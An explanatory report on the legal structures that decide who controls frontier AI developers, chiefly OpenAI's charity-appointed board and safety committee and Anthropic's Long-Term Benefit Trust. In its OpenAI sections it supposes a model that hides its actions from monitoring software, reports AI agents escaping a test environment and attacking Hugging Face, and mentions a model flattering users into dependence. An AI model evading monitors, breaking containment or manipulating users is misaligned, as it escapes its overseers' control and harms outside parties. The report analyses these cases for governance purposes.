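# Who controls frontier AI developers: boards, charities, trustees, founders and governments

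## How control of a company works

A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China build similar models. Nearly all of them are part of companies with a board of directors. Control of such a company means the power to choose and remove its directors, and who holds that power varies by developer. A charity holds it at OpenAI, a body of trustees shares it with the founders at Anthropic, and ordinary shareholders hold it at Microsoft. Some governments now want a share of it too.

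People ask who should have this power over AI companies in particular because a safety decision affects investors and the public differently. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that each extra week in the market with the best model earns a company money, while each extra week of testing gives its researchers more confidence that a launch would be safe. Investors lose money when the company waits. If it instead released an untested model that helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company and buy nothing from it. Economists call such harm an externality, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the word in the same article for risks to national security and the economy, and for the risk of models acting on their own.

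Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If postponing a launch cost the company a tenth of its sales for a month, it would lose about $550 million in revenue. The directors would have to weigh that certain loss against a harm that might never happen.

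People disagree about whether safety and profit conflict in this way. Anthropic's founders believe the two go together, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the company's trust. But the company's filing for its share listing warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In an article quoted by TIME, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors, say they expect self-regulation to fail under the pressure of profit whatever a company's structure, and want governments to step in. If they are right, the choice of directors matters less than the law, though somebody still has to make decisions about the next model until governments act.

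### Boards, managers and shareholders

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules apply to them. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. In practice, the board approves long-term plans and hires and fires the top executives, who run everything else. For the board to vote, a majority of directors must attend, and a majority of those present decides the outcome, unless the company's own documents set another rule. Listed companies often give most board seats to independent directors, who have no job at the company and no tie judged likely to sway them. Seven of the ten board candidates in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) fit that description.

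The decision to release a new model could belong to either the board or management, so a board can have full legal authority over a release without ever voting on it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the charity's board can halt the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave such decisions to its board.

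Shareholders elect the directors and must approve some major transactions, but they have no right to run the business. Open Casebook, a law teaching text, stresses this point because so many people assume the opposite. Even a majority owner has to act through the board. A Delaware court struck down one such owner's attempt to appoint the company's officers directly, according to the case note *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015).

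Shareholders can replace the board. By default, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without a reason. The exception is a staggered board, where directors serve three-year terms and only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director mid-term only for cause, which means serious misconduct or something close to it, unless the company's charter (its founding document, filed with the state) provides otherwise. Companies once liked staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. Most large American companies have since switched to yearly elections, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but Anthropic plans to stagger its board once most of its founders are no longer involved.

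### Share classes

A share normally carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits. A company's charter can separate the two by creating classes of shares with different voting rights. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, according to an investor letter from ICCR (2026), a coalition of shareholder groups. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2.196 billion Class A and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, so Class B made up 13.5% of the shares and had 60.9% of the votes. Alphabet also has a third class with no vote. Its Class B shares had 58.83% of the votes and its Class A shares had 41.17%, according to a 2026 Alphabet prospectus supplement on the website of the investment bank Stifel.

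A company can separate voting power entirely from the right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes one Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Its Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, have a full claim on profits and almost no votes.

Delaware law also allows a more direct method of control, in which a company's charter gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A single share can be enough to control the company, if the charter lets its holder elect enough of the board. The charity at OpenAI and the trust at Anthropic both rely on this rule.

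### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else or for a purpose. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the corporation and its shareholders. Loyalty requires good faith and rules out self-dealing. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, courts intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, and a charter may free directors from paying damages for a lack of care. A charter cannot free them from paying damages for disloyalty.

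Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith. This gives the directors of an ordinary company a good deal of room for caution. They can, for example, delay a model for six months on the ground that a disaster would ruin the business. But if they believe the delay is right for the world and bad for shareholders even in the long run, their duty of loyalty favours release.

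A director appointed by a trust or a founder owes loyalty to the company, not to whoever appointed them, and may vote against that party's wishes.

### Three legal forms for a company with a mission

A charity has no owners, so nobody can buy a majority of it, and its directors serve a stated purpose rather than shareholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the directors of the OpenAI Foundation owe their duties to the charity, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. A charity can own all or part of a business. The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's commercial company in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and appoints all of that company's directors. Because a charity has no shareholders to elect its own board, the sitting directors commonly choose their successors. The outside check on them is the attorney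 general, the state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities on the public's behalf.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a mission in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. A board may therefore choose safety at the shareholders' expense, but it does not have to. A decision satisfies the duty to balance if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could approve it.

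Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over the balance they strike, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they weigh. Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's offering, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion by The Tech Portal's figures. At that price, 2% would cost about $22 billion, while $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which many pension funds and some individuals could afford. A court would still apply the lenient test to the directors' decision. Apart from lawsuits, the main check on directors is a report to shareholders, at least every two years, on how well the company has promoted its stated benefit. The statute lets each company decide whether to make the report public.

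**The purpose trust.** In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Under English law, a trust with no such person fails because a court would have nobody in whose favour to make an order, as ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* explains. Charitable trusts are exempt because the attorney general can enforce them.

Delaware allows a further exception. Its purpose trust statute, as amended by *House Bill No. 103* in August 2025, permits a trust with no beneficiary to serve any declared purpose, charitable or not, that is possible to achieve. An "enforcer" takes the beneficiary's place in court. The trust document can name the enforcer, and if it doesn't, Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, can appoint one. Someone with a special interest in the purpose, beyond one shared by any member of the public,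 may normally ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The document can also limit the right to sue to the enforcer or another chosen person. The drafter therefore has a large say in who can enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's trust agreement gave the power to enforce it to the company itself and to groups of its long-standing shareholders.

A purpose trust must own shares in a company to have any power over it, and those shares determine what the trust can do.

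### A worked example

Alder, an invented Delaware company, has seven directors who stand for election every year. It has two classes of shares. The ordinary shares carry votes and a claim on profits, and they elect three directors. The founder, who is also chief executive and one of those three directors, owns 55% of the ordinary shares, and outside investors own 45%. The other class is one special share that elects the remaining four directors and has no claim on profits. A purpose trust holds the special share, and the trust's five trustees decide by majority.

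Suppose the founder wants to release a model that several directors think is dangerous. The quickest way to remove the founder as chief executive is a board vote. With all seven directors present, removal needs four votes, so the trust's four directors can do it without anyone else's support. The investors have no say. The founder can vote against removal but would lose if those four voted together. The founder would still keep a seat on the board, because only the ordinary shareholders can take it away without cause, and the founder holds most of their votes.

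Now suppose that one of the trust's four directors sides with the founder, so that the motion fails by four votes to three. The trustees can still get their way, in three steps:

1. At least three of the five trustees agree to act.
2. They use the special share to remove the dissenting director and elect a replacement.
3. The new board votes on the chief executive.

The trustees cannot skip the last step, because they are shareholders here and shareholders cannot dismiss an officer themselves. The replacement director also owes a duty to Alder and has to look at the evidence afresh, so he or she might decide not to dismiss the officer.

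The founder's defences depend mostly on the details of the charter. If Alder's charter staggered the directors' terms and had no special rule on removal, the trustees could not remove the dissenter without cause, and might have to wait up to three years for the dissenter's term to end. Alternatively, the charter might let a large majority of ordinary shares, say 85%, rewrite the trust's powers. The founder would then need the support of holders of another 30%, two thirds of what the outside investors own, before the trustees finished. Morley and colleagues describe such an override in Anthropic's original arrangement, as a failsafe for investors. A lawsuit is a weaker defence, because the business judgment rule protects a careful board.

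The investors have little formal power here. They cannot elect a single director while the founder keeps 55%, and even if they bought every ordinary share, they would choose only three of the seven directors. But they can withhold money and the staff can withhold work, powers that no charter records. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, by a valid vote in November 2023, but he was back within a week.

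### Who elects the board at eight developers

Two of these companies went public in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The Straits Times describes that listing as concentrating power with SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. Anthropic went public on 19 November.

| Developer | Kind of company | Who elects the board |
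| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charity | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote decides the other three |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed corporation | Class A and Class B shareholders, yearly; co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have most of the votes |
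| Meta | Listed corporation | Shareholders; founder Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed corporation | Shareholders, with voting power concentrated in Elon Musk |
| Microsoft | Listed corporation | Shareholders, yearly, with one vote per share and no controlling holder |
| Mistral | French company | Its shareholders, who include the founders and outside investors such as the chip-equipment maker ASML |
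| DeepSeek | Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, through a majority stake (as of 2025) |

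## The case for control by a charity: OpenAI

Of those eight developers, only OpenAI has a board appointed by a charity. The case for this arrangement is that a charity has no owners, so its directors do not answer to people who lose money when a launch is delayed.

A charity's directors also have a different duty from the board of a public benefit corporation, which may put safety ahead of shareholders' returns but does not have to. A charity has no shareholders whose returns its directors must consider. If they conclude that a model would harm the public their charity exists to benefit, they would breach their duty by approving it for the revenue.

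The charity can control the company without paying for most of it, because investors can supply the money while a special class of shares keeps control with the charity. The charity's board can also act on a model long before release, when no legislator has heard of it. If the board neglects its duty, a public official can take it to court.

The difficulty with control by a charity is raising the billions of dollars needed to train frontier models, since a charity cannot sell shares in itself. OpenAI has restructured twice to attract investors.

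### From the 2015 charity to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that planned to publish its findings and charge no royalties, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, an article by Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors in the subsidiary could earn profits up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but got no seat on the charity's board. Ebrahim puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, so the first $1 billion could have earned $100 billion before any surplus reached the charity.

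On paper, the charity had strong control. It managed the business directly, and OpenAI had promised to reserve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, for the charity to govern. But the charity did little else. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted there, cautions that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission. He considers whether its product is serving humanity just as important as whether the wealth it creates goes to charitable ends. The charity's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

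In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI removed the profit caps and let them own ordinary shares. That December, OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control and leave it to fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan and agreed to keep the charity in control. The revised restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

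Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the three versions. Its signatories, a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, had campaigned against the 2024 plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity's power over the business | Managed it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can halt a release |
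| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Power over AGI | Reserved for the charity | None mentioned | No special right |

The coalition judged the outcome much better than the 2024 plan but worse than the structure it replaced. The Foundation's share of the company's value is 26%, but its power over the board comes from a separate class of stock. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it described OpenAI as having ceded almost three quarters of the charity's control.

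### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI's charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General on 27 October 2025 that sets out terms for its control of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. While the Foundation holds the company's Class N stock, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock.

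The memorandum gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain points out that under the company's charter, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so it can make removal by this route very hard. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about nine tenths of their 74% to reach two thirds of the total. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need less than eight tenths of their shares. In either case, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

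The company needs the Foundation's written consent to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its charter that states the mission;
- sell or merge itself, or sell its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with narrow exceptions;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

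Together, these consent requirements prevent the usual ways of bypassing a controlling share, such as diluting its votes or merging the company into one where the share has no power. They do not cover ordinary business decisions, so the company's board can choose a chief executive, borrow money or set prices without asking the Foundation, although the Foundation could later replace the directors who did so.

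### Decisions where only the mission counts

Like those of any PBC, the directors of OpenAI's company balance profit against the mission and other interests in most decisions. On safety and security, however, the memorandum requires the company's charter to make them consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money or "any other interest". They would have to favour a delay that was good for the world but bad for investors.

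OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim noticed that the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024 omitted the word "safely", which earlier versions had included. In The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), he argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

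The change may matter less in law than it appears, because the memorandum ties both organisations to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not to the summary on a tax form, and the rule for directors expressly mentions safety and security. Ebrahim still has a point about how directors will apply the rule. The mission does not specify how much benefit to give up for a given reduction in risk, so two directors could both consider only the mission and reach opposite conclusions about a launch.

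The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed the clause but noted that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

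### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation enforces the safety rule mainly through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The memorandum provides for a contract giving the SSC an effective right of approval over what the company does on safety and security. The SSC can order safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

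OpenAI sets those thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework focuses on a few dangers, including biological and chemical research, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A model could therefore satisfy every threshold and still pose a danger that the drafters did not foresee, and the SSC could act on that danger.

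The chair of the SSC must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company's directors receive, including extra information on safety. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. The memorandum does not bar company directors from the committee's other seats. When Kolter joined in 2024, OpenAI listed Altman among the other members, though he left later that year.

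### Notice, reports and Delaware's part

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice gives the attorney general time to examine the plan, with outside experts at the Foundation's expense, and to go to court if necessary, but it does not give the office a veto. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the notice period. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice.

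Senior people at the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to do so twice a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under it.

Two of the promises were due around the first anniversary. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least one director besides the SSC's chair served only on its board, and it met that deadline on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The company also has to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) expected the first report around late October and had seen none by early September. The company appears not to have published one by early December. The memorandum sets no separate deadline for the first report, but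 on a natural reading of "at least annually" it is late.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained most of the same commitments in a separate statement. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of its beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One of Jennings's aims was to see that the charity got a fair share of the business, so she hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. If a future attorney general of California lost interest in OpenAI, Delaware's could still act on nearly all of the same commitments. One of the few exceptions is the duty to give notice before leaving California, which only California obtained.

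### If the committee halts a release

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had formally asked for delays twice and had met no resistance. Suppose the company's board resists next time. A new model passes every threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but testers find that it sometimes hides its actions from monitoring software. The SSC halts the release until engineers fix the problem. The company's nine directors think that the fix will take four months and that the danger is slight.

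The halt takes effect while they argue. The company has promised by contract to seek the SSC's approval, so if it released the model anyway, the Foundation could ask a court to enforce the contract. The directors cannot lawfully object that four months of lost sales will hurt investors, but they can object that the halt is bad for the mission, perhaps because the model would help hospitals or because customers will turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards. A good lawyer could recast many commercial reasons this way, so the rule restricts which arguments the directors can make more than which decisions they can reach.

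The directors' easiest course is to negotiate. The SSC can impose lesser measures as well as a complete halt, so it might allow a release to a few hundred vetted customers with extra monitoring. The company could also dispute whether the matter concerns safety and security. That argument would fail here, but it might succeed if the SSC's complaint were that the model flattered users and made them dependent on it. The outcome in that case would depend on the wording of a contract that OpenAI has not published.

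If the SSC won't change its decision, the company's directors can take the matter to the Foundation's full board, since a board can generally change the membership and powers of its own committees. The Foundation has 11 directors, so with everyone present six votes would be enough to narrow the SSC's authority. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, so directors who had failed to persuade the SSC could vote to narrow its authority themselves. They would first have to tell the attorney general about any material change to that authority, and they would owe their duty to the mission when they voted. The SSC's powers come from a board resolution of September 2024, which is also unpublished and may determine whether the board can overrule a single halt without changing those powers.

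The Foundation could instead support the SSC and replace the company's directors, which also takes six votes. Only two of the Foundation's directors don't also sit on the company's board, so at least four who sit on both would have to vote to replace fellow company directors or themselves.

Investors have no lawful way to force the release. At most, they could remove three of the nine directors in a year by a two-thirds vote, and the Foundation would name the successors. The SSC would remain in place. If the Foundation's board lifted the halt to protect revenue, an attorney general could sue its directors for breach of duty.

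### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so if the Foundation dismissed that board, its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over appointments becomes "effectively meaningless". That power could even protect them, because outside shareholders would find it hard to replace a board that appoints its own members.

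Some overlap is useful because directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans, while a wholly separate charity board would depend on what managers chose to tell it. Under the memorandum, the SSC's chair has the right to attend meetings and see papers, and the Foundation could give other directors the same access. Christiano already attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Nine shared directors therefore seem unnecessary if their only purpose is to keep the charity informed.

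OpenAI has responded by adding an independent voice and leaving the rest of the overlap in place. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now also sits on the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He writes that neither OpenAI nor the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

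Christiano therefore seems unlikely to approve a launch just because the company wants it. But he also advises the US government on AI, and has agreed to recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He and Kolter hold two of the board's 11 votes. They can record an objection and try to persuade colleagues, but they need four more directors to win a vote of the full board.

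The memorandum's other remedy is for outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer to train the shared directors each year on the duties they owe to each board.

### Part-time overseers without known staff

SSC members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only that March. Its announced hires included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jacob Trefethen, a specialist in health and science grants, each to lead a grant programme.

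Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". This division suggests that safety staff belong at the company, where the models are, and that a second set of researchers at the Foundation would duplicate their work. The argument is reasonable for research but weaker for oversight, because a committee that depends entirely on the company's staff learns about problems from the people whose work it is supposed to check.

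The memorandum already requires the company to lend the Foundation staff, research and access to models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so the SSC would probably also need a few experts of its own. The Foundation can afford them. WTOP News reports that the Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, and 1% of that would pay twenty specialists $500,000 each.

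### What counts as safety and security

OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the SSC had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also criticizes the mission-only rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law because of its cost to the company.

The most important uncertainty may be how much power the SSC has over models that OpenAI has not released. The SSC oversees "model development and deployment", which should include training and testing, but the only drastic power the memorandum describes is halting a release. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A veto over release would have come too late to prevent this. That November, California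 sued the Foundation and the company over the attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

The vague wording has one advantage over a precise list of the SSC's powers, which is that it lets the committee claim authority over dangers nobody had foreseen. That works only if the committee has the final say on what the wording means. OpenAI could settle whether it does by publishing the contract, which the memorandum requires it to give to the attorney general.

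### Directors with interests in OpenAI's business

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board easily meets this requirement if independence only means not being an employee.

Critics point to the directors' other business interests. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon, to both boards. Their banks are such prominent customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and official OpenAI partner. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chip maker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after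 the memorandum.

OpenAI presents the two bankers as an improvement in its governance. Vince is to chair the audit committee as the company prepares to sell shares to the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Someone who runs a large bank is well qualified to check accounts, and a director whose bank is a customer would not necessarily favour early launches, since the bank might prefer a reliable model to a new one. These ties matter more on the Foundation's board, where the same people have to judge whether the company's commercial plans serve the public. A stricter rule could let customers and suppliers sit on the company's board but keep them off the Foundation's.

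### The charity's own stake

A charity that owns 26% of a company also has a financial reason to want it to grow. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If halting a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice what it had pledged in grants for the year.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the SSC. A single delay would probably matter little. To rise tenfold over 15 years, the share price must grow about 16.6% a year. If a halt stopped growth for four months, the rate needed over the remaining time would be about 17.0%. The warrant gives the Foundation a stronger motive to oppose anything that would slow the company for years, such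 as a long pause in training or a strict limit on what it may sell.

OpenAI argues that the stake serves the mission because it makes the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success and pays for its charitable work. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, without a timetable. A legal rule also bars anyone from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could argue that money for curing diseases is part of the mission, and that a richer Foundation would therefore benefit humanity more. The memorandum does not address whether that reasoning is allowed. If it is, the Foundation's stake would let its directors justify almost any profitable launch as serving the mission.

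### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Charities that control large businesses are rare in the United States but common in Denmark, where foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange did at least as well as other companies listed there, measured by risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits and market value relative to assets. Economists had reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because no owner profits personally from monitoring the managers.

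*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), a later paper by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. These findings are evidence against the objection that a business without ordinary owners will be badly run.

The studies of Danish foundations provide much less evidence about whether a charity would give up profit for safety. They measured commercial success, and a foundation could do well on those measures without ever refusing a profitable product. Danish foundations also tend to own established companies that can pay for their own growth, often after a founder donated the shares. OpenAI depends on outside investors for tens of billions of dollars, and they can ask for changes in its structure in return, as they did in 2024.

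In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008, and measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from its company's. Companies with more separation tended to be more profitable. The study cannot show that separation caused the higher profits, and a more profitable company is not necessarily a safer one. But the result gives OpenAI, whose boards overlap, a commercial reason as well as a charitable one to put more people on the Foundation's board who do not also run the company.

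## The case for trustees who choose the directors: Anthropic

Anthropic gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the power to choose most of its directors. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not run it. The arrangement is meant to give investors a board that manages the business in the usual way, while giving the public some influence over who sits on it.

In its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic said that directors face pressure from shareholders, who choose them and can sue them, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the harm a company does to them, but the general public cannot. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but the public cannot replace them if they don't. To address this, Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder", which votes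 on directors but gains nothing when the share price rises.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to influence rare decisions with extreme consequences, rather than supervise everyday business, where it expected safety and profit to be mostly compatible. They could, for example, make sure the company's leaders had good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor might then reach the market first.

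Investors also have a reason to like this distance between the trustees and management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Anthropic's trustees have no direct power to do this, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Only Anthropic's directors can dismiss the chief executive, and they have to consider what it would cost investors.

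The trust also makes it hard for a buyer to take over the company and abandon its mission. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse. At Anthropic, a buyer who acquired every publicly traded share still could not elect most of the board.

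Finally, a trust avoids the trouble OpenAI's charity had raising money, because it can keep one special share while the company sells as many ordinary shares as investors will buy. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion ordinary shares in November 2026, worth about $93.5 billion. The Tech Portal reports that companies including Nvidia and Microsoft invested another $26 billion privately. None of these sales reduced the number of directors the trust elects.

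### How the trust works

The trust grew out of a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The company and its lawyers then spent two years looking for weaknesses in the plan. Three of those lawyers, Morley and colleagues, wrote the fullest account of the trust, so the account is a better guide to what the designers intended than to how well the trust works.

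The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust, and its purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances its investors' returns, the interests of people it affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust does not require them to put safety first. It affects only who Anthropic's directors are. Those directors still weigh shareholders' financial interests in every decision, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore them when deciding about safety.

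The trust holds Class T stock, which gives it the power to elect and remove certain directors. In 2023 it elected one of the company's five directors. It was to elect two and then three as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets, and in any case within four years. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, while a larger one affects society more and needs more checks. Anthropic separately created a board seat for its newer investors to fill.

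Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. They must consult the chief executive and the directors about appointments but need not follow their advice. A sixth trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has a few administrative powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware law.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort and expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. It must also tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. This right to notice is much weaker than the OpenAI charity's power to block a merger or a change of mission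 by withholding written consent. To stop such an action, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to drop it or replace enough of them before the board acted.

### Today's trustees and directors

The first trustees were:

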